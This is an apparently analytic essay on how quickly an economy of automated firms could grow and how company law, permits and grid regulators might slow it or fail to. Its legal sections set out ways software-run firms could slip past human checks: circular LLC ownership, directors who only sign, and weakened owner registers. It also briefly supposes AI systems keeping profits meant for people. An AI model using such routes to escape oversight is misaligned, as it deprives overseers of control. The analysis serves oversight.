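Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose that buying a gearbox takes 60 days, and 45 of them are spent on search, bargaining, contracts, approval and payment. If those steps became instant, the purchase would take 15 days, four times faster than before. If they became only ten times faster, the purchase would be 3.1 times faster. If the supplier has to make the gearbox to order and those steps take only 15 of the 60 days, making them instant would speed up the purchase by just 1.33 times.

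The table divides up the 60 days. All the durations are illustrative.

| | Gearbox in stock | Gearbox made to order |
|---|---|---|
| Search, bargaining, contract and payment | 33 days | 11 days |
| Human approval | 12 days | 4 days |
| Manufacture and shipping | 15 days | 45 days |
| Total without agents | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total with instant agents and the same human approval | 27 days (2.2 times faster) | 49 days (1.2 times faster) |
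| Total with instant agents and no human approval | 15 days (4 times faster) | 45 days (1.33 times faster) |

Once agents do the rest of the office work, dropping human approval cuts the wait for a gearbox in stock by almost half, but the wait for one made to order by only 8%. The request probably spends most of the twelve days that approval takes in somebody's inbox, and a manager who replied within a day would bring the wait for the gearbox in stock down to 16 days. The steelmaker could therefore keep a human check and lose hardly any speed, provided that the manager can judge the order in a day and doesn't have hundreds of others waiting.

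Faster purchasing also doesn't make a company grow proportionally faster. A steel plant that uses ten bearings a day and waits 60 days for an order needs about 600 bearings in stock or on order. If orders take 15 days, it needs about 150. Holding fewer bearings frees some money once, but the plant makes no more steel. Contracting speed matters more when each contract has to wait for the one before it, as when a company can't order the foundations of a new mill until it has chosen the machines that will stand on them.

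### When trade turns inward

According to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated firms negotiate faster and can handle more deals, and over time they come to trade with each other. A simple calculation shows how early this could happen. Let *a* be the share of suppliers that are automated, and let *w* be how many times likelier an automated buyer is to choose one of them than an otherwise similar supplier run by people. The share of its purchases that go to automated suppliers is

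wa ÷ (wa + 1 − a)

If *w* = 10, the low end of the first-offer advantage that Bansal and colleagues report, automated suppliers get 9% of an automated buyer's spending when they make up 1% of suppliers, 53% when they make up 10%, and 91% when they make up half. Automated firms could therefore buy mainly from each other while people still ran nine-tenths of suppliers. These figures are only an illustration, because the sellers in that study were all software and differed only in who replied first.

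The preference may also strengthen as automated firms multiply. Suppose a buyer can't assemble a machine until five suppliers have all replied and delivered their parts. If half of suppliers are fast and the buyer picks at random, all five will be fast only 3% of the time. If 90% are fast, it happens 59% of the time. Replacing one of five slow suppliers saves no time, because the buyer still waits for the other four, but replacing the last slow one removes the whole delay. At some point the buyer might also stop paying for the phone line and sales meetings that only human suppliers need.

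The value of a fast reply depends on what the delay costs. If money costs the steelmaker 10% a year, waiting for a $40,000 gearbox costs it about $11 a day, so a supplier that charges $200 less can be up to 18 days slower and still be the better deal. If the conveyor has broken down and the plant is losing $10,000 a day, the fastest supplier is the better choice at almost any price. A sensible buyer would weigh price against delay for each order, but the agents in Microsoft's simulation took the first offer even though they had instructions to find the lowest price.

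A company run by people can also get most of the advantage by using a sales agent that answers in seconds, while people keep running the foundry and deciding what to make. Quick replies would then favour any firm with automated sales, which is a much weaker tendency than the one in Critch's story. For automated firms to trade mostly with each other, as he describes, they would also need to make things more cheaply or quickly, or human-run firms would have to be slow to adopt sales agents.

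Inward trade would be harder to oversee than the same amount of automation inside separate companies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that dealings between different companies' agents can fail in ways that no single company's controls can address. They distinguish shared environments with agreed rules from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. If the steelmaker and its suppliers traded through a marketplace, the marketplace's operator could keep records and suspend an agent that misbehaved. On the open internet, an overseer might have to reconstruct events from each company's own logs.

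### The missing statistic

A single ratio would show whether trade was turning inward:

inward ratio = automated suppliers' share of automated firms' purchases ÷ automated suppliers' share of all business purchases

If automated firms made 2% of all sales to businesses but supplied 20% of what other automated firms bought, the ratio of the second share to the first would be 10. A ratio of 1 would mean that automated buyers had no preference for automated suppliers. The ratio could also rise without anyone changing supplier. Steelmakers have always bought from mines, for example, so it would rise if both industries automated at the same time. A statistician would therefore have to compare each firm's suppliers before and after it automated. A closed loop also requires automated firms to sell mainly to each other, so their sales need the same calculation.

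No statistical office appears to publish either figure. National accounts measure trade between industries but don't separate automated firms from the rest. The Census Bureau's fortnightly AI question covers a company's own use of AI, not its suppliers'. Some tax authorities, including Belgium's, record sales between individual companies to collect value-added tax. These authorities could calculate the ratio if they knew which companies ran without people.

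## Reinvestment, construction and the doubling time of an automated economy

To grow, a steelmaker that can order a gearbox in minutes still has to spend part of its earnings on furnaces, power lines, robots and computer chips, then wait for builders to finish them. In a production web, the builders and suppliers are also automated, so the steel goes into new power stations and robots that help make more steel. The speed of this loop largely determines how much time human overseers have to act.

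### The growth equation

Let *K* be the capital of the automated firms, meaning their factories, machines, robots, computers and power plants. Each unit of capital produces *v* units of output a year, after subtracting the materials it uses up. The firms reinvest a share *s* of that output, and a fraction *d* of their capital wears out each year, so

yearly change in K = s·v·K − d·K

Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate *g*, and the doubling time follows from it (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2):

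g = s·v − d and doubling time = 0.69 ÷ g

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1. If *v* is 0.3, the firms grow at 0.14 a year and double in five years. If *v* is 1.5, they grow at 1.1 a year and double in about seven and a half months.

The equation gives a realistic doubling time for today's economy. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), so *s* is about 0.2. With illustrative values of 0.4 for *v* and 0.05 for *d*, output doubles in 23 years. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

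Saving more can't speed up growth much today. A new factory is of little use without staff, as Binder points out, and nobody can manufacture workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before and *v* falls. Robots and AI systems would change this because they are themselves capital. If the loop can make its own workers, *v* stays roughly constant as the economy grows, and a high rate of reinvestment keeps producing fast growth. All the fast estimates depend on this assumption, so it is the first one to question.

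### Waiting for the factory to open

A half-built factory produces nothing. Suppose there is a build lag of *L* years between paying for capital and its first output. The capital that starts work today was then a purchase out of the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The equation becomes

g = s·v·e^(−gL) − d

The growth rate now appears on both sides of the equation, because a delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. The simplest way to solve the equation is to guess *g*, calculate the right-hand side and adjust the guess until the two sides agree. With *s* = 0.8, *v* = 1.5, *d* = 0.1 and a lag of one year, *g* is about 0.575, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, nearly twice as long as without the lag.

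| Build lag | Doubling time if *v* = 0.3 | Doubling time if *v* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 0.63 years |
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 0.95 years |
| 1 year | 6.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 7.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |

A lag also reduces the benefit of better machines. Raising *v* from 1.5 to 15 would make the economy grow about eleven times as fast without a lag, but only about three times as fast with a lag of one year.

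Construction delays the return on investment by less than the full building time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the opening post of a technical series, points out that a builder pays for materials gradually and installs the last of them just before the factory opens. On average, the capital is idle for about half the construction time, so a two-year project counts as a lag of about one year.

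### An estimate from the industrial accounts

The best evidence about *v* comes from input-output tables, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the American tables for 2017. The technical series gives the equations and uses the same tables and method, so the series and Binder's essay amount to a single estimate.

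A made-up economy with a single product illustrates the method. Its factories contain 80 tonnes of machine parts and produce 100 tonnes a year. Of that output, 40 tonnes are used up as materials and 8 tonnes replace worn-out parts. The remaining 52 tonnes can go to expansion, so the economy can grow at a rate of 52 ÷ 80, or 0.65 a year, and double in about thirteen months. In the growth equation, *v* is 0.75, *d* is 0.1 and *s* is 1.

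With about 400 industries, the calculation also requires finding the right mix of outputs, because a builder who has run out of copper can't make up for it with more steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest. That mix contains a lot of machinery, metal and construction and hardly any consumer goods.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* replaces every worker in the tables with robots and computing power and finds a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year at today's factory hours. Running the same factories much harder, as in a national emergency, raises the rate to 0.79. Doubling the capital cost of mining and adding average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures then lowers it to 0.59. That gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, which happens to match the earlier example, though the assumptions differ. If a tenth of capital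 wears out each year, 0.79 implies a *v* of about 0.9, well below 1.5. The post also assumes shorter lags and has firms reinvest everything.

If automated firms grew at a rate of 0.59 a year while the human-run economy grew at 3%, the growth gap would be about 0.56. Automated firms would then go from 1% to half of output in about eight years. The tables don't show that such a gap will appear, but they give a reason to think it is physically possible.

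The estimate doesn't depend on future inventions, apart from the AI and robots themselves. A calculation for 18 rich countries gave broadly similar results. According to the post, its figure is also in line with several earlier ones, including that of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), but those estimates also assume full automation. The post treats a forecast of slow growth as a forecast that full automation won't happen, and whether it will happen is the right question to debate.

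Robots have to be reasonably cheap. If a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, as Binder supposes, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but no humanoid on sale can do most of a factory worker's job. A robot that cost $100,000 and did a quarter as much work per hour would need about a year and a half to pay for itself. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference to growth, but in the series, at today's factory hours, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two.

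Energy is a tighter limit. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an economy that ran on today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels could grow at a rate of no more than 0.48 a year, because making the panels takes so much energy and equipment. The post also describes a flimsy panel that would last only one year, and estimates that a power system built from such panels could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on materials that nobody yet produces at scale, and the system would still grow far more slowly than Critch's six-hour factories.

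### Starting from today's economy

A doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of houses and shops but comparatively few plants that make machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how quickly this mix could change, assuming that robots can do every job from the start and that people's consumption never falls. It measures progress by the output of utilities, since power stations take a lot of capital and everything else needs energy.

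If the economy reinvests up to half its output and the average lag is six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With a one-year lag and a 30% reinvestment rate, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The slow early years would give overseers some time, but they would get little warning from the output figures of the faster growth that follows.

In a simpler version of the calculation, total output doubles in about five years if investors divert 13% of national income to the automated sector, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. A 130-fold cut in initial investment adds only about seven years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

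Actual robot production is tiny. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. That number had been doubling every six months, but customers bought the robots mostly for research and publicity. The established robotic arm industry made about 570,000 arms a year, and its output was doubling only every eight years.

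Denain and Rivière also concluded that the first part to run out would be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Their humanoid design needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. If a breakthrough made robots hugely useful at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The technical series has more than 20 million robots in existence about four years after full automation, which fits only the upper part of that range. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots.

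Wartime production shows how fast industry can grow when money is no obstacle. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, according to Denain and Rivière, so wartime production doubled about every eight months. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with the government paying. These cases show that single industries can keep up the pace that the tables suggest, but not that a whole economy can, because the plane makers took workers, metal and machine tools from other industries.

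### A model that expects investors to know

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models the years before full automation. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. In the model, building capital quickly costs extra, and users can add an input, such as land, that investment cannot increase.

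*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the model, on its default settings, projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Growth was still around 3% a year in 2026. Higher investment accounts for much of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, the model's optimal AI spending for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project.

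The model produces that sum because a single planner makes all the decisions and, by default, knows how well AI will work. Automation could save about $50 trillion a year in wages, so almost any spending looks worthwhile to the planner. Real investors don't know whether the machines will work, and many remember previous bubbles. Epoch AI offers a setting for such doubts, which would make investment more gradual. The doubts might not last once the first automated factories had made their owners rich.

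### How long construction takes now

The six-month average lag for structures in the technical series implies about a year of building work. China can already build faster than that. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though refitting an old car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

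Lead times vary even more for other parts of the loop. Elon Musk's company xAI says it got its first large data centre in Memphis running in about four months in 2024, but it used an existing factory building. The chip maker TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. In Georgia, the Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor took ten years from the first concrete in 2013 to commercial operation. Geologists found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, and it is still not being mined commercially.

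Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's calculations, so a rise in its costs slows growth very little. Long delays in opening mines are a different problem, because an economy that doubles every 1.2 years becomes more than 300 times as large in ten years. The owner of a mine with a ten-year lead time would have to plan for an economy of that size, which nobody would do. Copper would instead become expensive, mining companies would dig faster at existing sites, and manufacturers would switch to aluminium for wiring, which the series describes as workable for most electrical uses. If those measures fell short, the economy would grow more slowly until new mines opened.

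Robots working day and night could shorten excavation and concrete pouring. But much of the wait for a mine or a reactor is spent on surveys, permits, lawsuits and raising finance, which faster construction equipment would not speed up.

### Permission to connect

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited them. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The state's record demand, set less than two weeks earlier, was 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Some requests are probably duplicates, since a 2025 Texas law requires developers to disclose any similar ones they have filed elsewhere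 in the state.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, postponed a study that would have determined how much power each project in the first batch could have. Two weeks later, the state was planning to audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). The audit covers each project's financing, its use of power and water, its effect on neighbours, and who controls it. ERCOT had already meant to audit several of the projects, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that nobody knew how long the audits would take and advised lenders to allow for open-ended delays.

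Texas is a useful test of how easily regulation can slow construction. Binder doubts that regulation could stop an automated economy for long, because the builders would move to the next state and make it rich. The exceptions to the Texas order give this some support, since it may not cover data centres that generate all their own power, or projects in about fifty counties outside ERCOT's region. But Texas had seemed to be the kind of state that builders would move to. Less than a year earlier Abbott had called it the centre of American AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and New York had begun a year-long halt of its own in July. A state that welcomes construction can start restricting it once residents worry about their bills and their water.

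A predictable wait for a permit needn't slow growth as much as a wait during construction, because a company can apply in advance and put off spending until it has an answer. But it has to apply for what it will need when the wait ends. If an industry doubles every year and a grid connection takes three years, companies need to request eight times the power they now use. To a regulator, these requests would look much like the queue in Texas, which mixes honest forecasts with speculation.

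A regulator whose capacity doesn't grow has a much larger effect. Suppose a grid now supplies 90 gigawatts and its operator can study and approve another 10 each year. Supply takes nine years to double and another eighteen to double again, however fast robots can build. Growth that would otherwise compound becomes linear. This is one of the few cases where a shortage of human attention slows the firms down instead of letting them outgrow oversight, although it also gives them a strong reason to lobby for automatic approval or buy their own turbines.

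### The slowest essential input

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a more general version of the same objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that if production needs many inputs that can't easily replace each other, the ones that are essential but hard to improve limit growth. The same effect, on a smaller scale, kept software releases from rising as fast as lines of code.

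A small example shows how strong it can be. Let *A* be the work that machines do and *B* an essential input that only people can supply, both starting at 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, both illustrative, output is

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

If *A* doubles every year while *B* grows by 2%, output rises by 35% in the first year. Between the fifth and tenth years, output grows by less than 3% a year, even though *A* is more than a thousand times its original size by the tenth year. Almost all of that growth comes from *B*.

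Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested this idea on American history. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. Yet decades of rapidly improving machines never made the economy take off, because the unautomated tasks held it back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output is only 4% higher by 2040 in one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Their draft is preliminary, and the numbers may change.

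Even Jones doesn't rule out rapid growth. In his fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post. At that rate, output would double in less than six years. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%, which would double output in about two and a half years, because he thinks automation will come sooner. The two agree on what would happen if machines took on the remaining tasks, but disagree on when they will. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

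The research institute RAND also arrives at a much lower figure than Binder. It compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can replace them completely. Yearly growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second, and RAND treats this result as an upper bound. If the first world's economy grew by, say, 2% a year, the second's would double in about twelve years.

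Binder replies that workers who lose their jobs to machines can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people are still needed for one task in twenty, twenty times as many of them can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, by which time AI may be able to do the remaining tasks too. This reply works well if the remaining task is something like driving a crane, less well if the task takes years to learn, and not at all if production is held up by something other than labour, such as a permit or a five-year safety trial.

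Binder also relies on an input's share of output, and a small share can be misleading. Chips were a small part of a car's cost in 2021, but a chip shortage stopped assembly lines around the world. Readers of the technical series raised the same point about the most advanced chips, which need lithography machines that very few companies can make. The series' author replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that firms could order more in advance, but admitted not having studied the problem in detail.

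Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Economists usually forecast GDP, which weights each good by how much people spend on it. Binder counts physical output, which can grow much faster than spending if prices fall. Output of steel and electricity could therefore double every year or two while GDP grew at 10%, because most of people's spending would go to things like haircuts and lawsuits. A machine economy doesn't need services like haircuts, so they wouldn't slow its growth. A regulator that has to inspect factories should also care more about how many there are than about GDP.

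The objection is therefore strongest against claims that AI will soon make everyone rich. It is weaker against a production web that supplies only itself, but it still applies to every input the web can't make. Those inputs currently include advanced chips, legal permission and the know-how of people who run mines.

### Who buys the output?

One reader of the technical series asked who would want a new car every other day, arguing that if production exists to serve people, it shouldn't be able to grow faster than their demand for goods. Another reader replied by comparing this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the speed of expansion wouldn't depend on whether the local wildlife wanted the products.

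The answer is right about the physical side. A car needs a driver or a passenger, but a steel beam can go into a power station that supplies the steel mill. In national accounts, a firm's purchase of the beam is demand, just like a family's purchase of a car. With *s* = 0.8, firms buy four-fifths of all output from each other and people buy the remaining fifth. Sales keep growing as long as firms keep expanding.

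The comparison leaves out whether the owners would be willing to fund this. Scott Alexander's doubt about who would fund a closed loop applies here, but investors could fund one without wanting it, as long as they expect a growing company to pay them later or somebody else to buy their shares. Each year, waiting a little longer can look sensible. If they lost confidence that they would ever be paid, investment could collapse, as it has in ordinary booms.

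Rivalry between countries is another motive to reinvest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* considers two countries of equal size whose economies could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. A government that fears its neighbour may find that gap hard to accept, whatever its citizens would like to buy, and it can always order more weapons.

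Most people would still want some of the benefits early. If the reinvested share jumped from 0.2 to 0.8, consumption would fall by three quarters and, at one doubling every 1.2 years, take about two and a half years to recover. An elected government would probably not survive that, so the calculation for today's economy holds consumption at its present level or lets it rise. Even then, Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factory employment might rise during the boom, so a government watching for job losses could miss its start.

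An automated economy can therefore keep growing without human customers, as long as its owners, or software deciding for them, choose to reinvest. How much they reinvest strongly affects the speed of growth. With *v* = 1.5, *d* = 0.1 and a lag of one year, lowering the reinvested share from 0.8 to 0.4 lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, and lowering it to 0.2 lengthens it to 4.4. A tax or a rule on dividends could lower the share without anyone having to understand how the factories work, provided that the firms still obey orders to pay out.

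## Where company law and ownership slow the process

Under company law, a person has to found a company, sit on its board, own its shares and sign for its bank account. These requirements could slow a production web, which would need many new companies and would probably buy many old ones. How much they slow it depends on what the person does. A director who signs whatever the software sends adds only a few minutes, while an official who studies a merger for a year and can go to court to stop it is a real check.

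### Founding a company and opening its account

Suppose an automated steelmaker wants a subsidiary to run a new mill. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) reports that Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000, and that Arizona charged $50 for its ordinary service. The founder can be another company, and the registrar doesn't ask who or what will make the decisions.

LoPucki thought the best way to find companies with no human owner was to make every company name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A company controlled by software would have to admit this or name a false owner, and investigators report that front men usually confess when confronted. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law at the start of 2021, created such a requirement, but companies didn't have to start reporting until January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury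 exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. Even a complete register would help only with ownerless firms. An automated steelmaker with ordinary shareholders would name them truthfully, but they might still know nothing about the business.

Banks are stricter. An American bank must identify anyone who owns a quarter or more of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. This usually takes days, or weeks if the ownership is complicated. It's a real check on identity but not on conduct, and the steelmaker could name the same person as the controller of a hundred subsidiaries. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that a program can earn and spend the digital currency Bitcoin without any bank. That would be enough for a business that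 sells data storage, but a steelmaker would also need landowners and mines to accept the currency.

### One human director

Every member of a Delaware corporation's board must be a human (a "natural person"), but a board needs only one member, according to the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*. The board can act without meeting if all its members consent electronically. A director can also sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, or when a specified event occurs within that time, such as a fall in the price of ore. A sole director could therefore approve a year's foreseeable decisions in about seven sittings. Most purchases would not need the director's approval, because boards leave ordinary business to managers.

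A company may not need even the one director, because the same section lets its founding document give the board's powers to someone else. LoPucki tried this by founding BA 230 Corporation, which has no board and is managed by an LLC, and Delaware registered it. The law professor Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reads the law as requiring human directors. LoPucki's experiment doesn't settle the matter, since a registrar's acceptance of a form doesn't bind a court.

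A company that kept a human director could still reduce the job to a formality. LoPucki describes how whoever controls the votes can choose the directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refuse. Nearly every country forbids directors to simply follow such orders, because they must serve what they believe to be the company's interests, but LoPucki finds the practice common and effective. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) normally lets them do so by signing a document, without a meeting or prior notice, so a parent company could replace a director the same day he questioned its instructions.

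The requirement to have a human director still has some force because a director can go to prison for fraud. A cautious person might refuse to join the boards of a thousand companies he can't follow, or charge a great deal to do so.

### How much does a director have to check?

Delaware courts expect directors to try in good faith to set up a system that warns them when the company breaks the law. This duty to monitor is the main legal reason for a board to keep people checking the machines, though it adds no fixed delay to any decision. Fagan argues that boards could meet the duty with less and less human checking, even without a change in the law.

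Fagan gives the example of a company that prepares tax returns with software that reads the tax code and updates its own advice. At first the board has to decide whether human specialists should check each update. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan thinks directors could fulfil their duty without having specialists check it. They would still have to make sure that the software stays better, perhaps just by confirming that it is up to date. He notes that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. As machines also become better at monitoring, directors would have less reason to do the monitoring themselves.

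Fagan writes that managers "should be permitted" to rely on software as they rely on honest subordinates, provided they have good reasons for their confidence. He bases this proposal on older cases about human staff, and courts may not accept it. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on any other "person" the company has carefully chosen for their expertise, but it doesn't mention software. A lawyer could argue that a report from an AI system is a company record, or that the expert is the firm that sold the system. Fagan also cites another scholar, Katja Langenbucher, who holds that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it.

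The comparison with a calculator is weakest on oversight, because anyone can check a sum, but a board can compare tax software with human specialists only while the company still employs some. After they leave, the evidence that the software is better comes from the software, its seller or another AI system. The AI boss that Anthropic used to supervise an AI shopkeeper had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper. A court could require boards to keep an independent group of human testers, which would preserve the comparison at modest cost. If courts accept the software's own reports instead, the people who understood the work could all be gone within a few years without any director breaking the law.

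### Votes, mergers and licences

Shareholders vote on mergers, dissolution, the sale of most of a company's assets and changes to its founding document. Delaware generally requires between 10 and 60 days' notice of a meeting, according to Faegre Drinker, though a subsidiary with a single owner can skip the meeting. But a company usually needs no shareholder vote to build a factory or borrow to pay for one, so the voting requirement would hardly slow a firm that expanded by building.

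Merger review is slower and more serious. Companies that plan a large deal in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then wait again, normally for another 30 days, before completing the deal. Such investigations often take about a year, though only a few percent of deals get one. Officials read the companies' documents, question their customers and can sue to block the purchase. But they assess whether the deal would reduce competition, not whether people could still follow what the combined company did. A purchase that joined a mine to a steelworks could pass easily and still help a production web become self-sufficient.

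Transferring land involves a deed and an entry in a register, and typically takes weeks. A buyer can avoid this by acquiring the company that owns the land, because the deed stays in that company's name. But the American nuclear regulator must approve a change of control over a company that holds a reactor licence, and the communications regulator has a similar power over broadcasters. Approval can take months, and officials can refuse it.

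The table's times are rough estimates, apart from the legal minimums.

| Step in the United States | Time it adds | Real check or signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | An hour to a few days | Signature |
| Directors' approval | Minutes to days | Signature, unless a director fears liability |
| Duty to monitor | No fixed time | Real only if directors can judge the reports |
| Shareholder vote | None to one day with a single owner; at least 10 days if there is a meeting | Depends on whether the owners understand the proposal |
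| Bank identity check | Days to weeks | Real check on identity |
| Merger review | 30 days, or about a year with an investigation | Real check on competition |
| Transfer of land | Weeks, or none if the buyer acquires the company that owns it | Mostly signature |
| Transfer of a sensitive licence | Months | Real check |

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has worked out how a company might exist with no human owner. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange almost everything through a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2015), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, observes that this agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm produces. For example, if the agreement commits the company to buying what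 a certain program selects, the program's output becomes the company's decision.

In Bayern's 2014 version, a person founds an LLC, writes the program into the operating agreement and then resigns as the only member. The uniform LLC act, a model that several states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them, so Bayern concluded that the founder could remove it in the agreement. One permissive state would be enough, because a company can choose the state whose law governs it. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that memberless companies can exist only briefly under the uniform act and New York law, and LoPucki also found this version questionable.

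A later version of Bayern's method avoids the gap in membership. The founder sets up two companies, puts the same program in charge of both, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies, but no person owns either company. LoPucki thinks this probably works in all or nearly all American states. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for equivalents in German, Swiss and British law. LoPucki says Britain and Switzerland prohibit circular ownership, but he thinks a founder could get around this with a chain of companies in several countries or a person who holds the shares and follows instructions.

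Some critics expect judges to block the technique even if the statutes allow it, because they fear robots or think the law exists to serve humans. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects these objections. Fagan thinks current law probably prohibits companies without human managers, though he considers the LLC the surest way to create one. The disagreement may last until someone sues such a company and a judge has to decide whether it legally exists.

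Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about whether ownerless companies would matter. Bayern sees little new danger, since software can already do almost everything a company can if one person or existing company cooperates. LoPucki replies that people restrain the companies they control. A human might refuse to be cruel, would fear prison, and can't be copied, whereas a program could set up an identical company in another country before a court closed the first. He expects ownerless companies to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest.

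Bayern's point is the stronger one for a production web. An automated steelmaker could borrow, buy insurance and open accounts more easily with ordinary shareholders than with none. Firms with human owners could therefore form the entire web, and a ban on memberless companies wouldn't slow it much. Memberless companies matter more later, if AI systems try to keep profits that would otherwise go to people.

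### Finding an owner for ownerless software

Software might also lose its owner by accident. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter whose ownership records disappear while it goes on collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that when AI agents create other agents without being told to, nobody owns the new ones. If nobody pays tax on their earnings, these agents could undercut firms that do pay.

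A simple calculation suggests that this advantage would be small at ordinary rates of return. Suppose two kinds of firm earn 10% a year on their capital and reinvest everything, but one pays the American federal tax of 21% on its profits. The untaxed firms grow by 10% a year and the taxed firms by 7.9%, so the ratio of untaxed to taxed capital rises by about 1.9% a year. Untaxed firms would need about 240 years to go from 1% to half of all capital. If capital returned 70% a year, they would need about 51 years. The advantage is smaller still over firms that buy a lot of machinery, because American firms can usually deduct most of its cost at once.

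Fagan proposes that courts give stray software to its creator if they can trace that person. If they can't, and the software runs on a big company's cloud servers, it should belong to whoever first breaks its encryption and takes control of it. The government could pay a bounty if the software was harmful or not worth capturing. Assigning an owner would give the tax office someone to bill, but it wouldn't necessarily restore oversight, since the new owner would profit by leaving the software running and might not know how it worked.

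### Laws that give software a role, or refuse it one

Wyoming's laws let code manage an organisation, but they are written on the assumption that it has members. A 2021 law let decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that make decisions partly through code on a blockchain, register as LLCs. In its original form, the law also let a smart contract manage the LLC, provided that people could update the code. An LLC that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve. In 2024 Wyoming added a non-profit form that requires at least 100 members.

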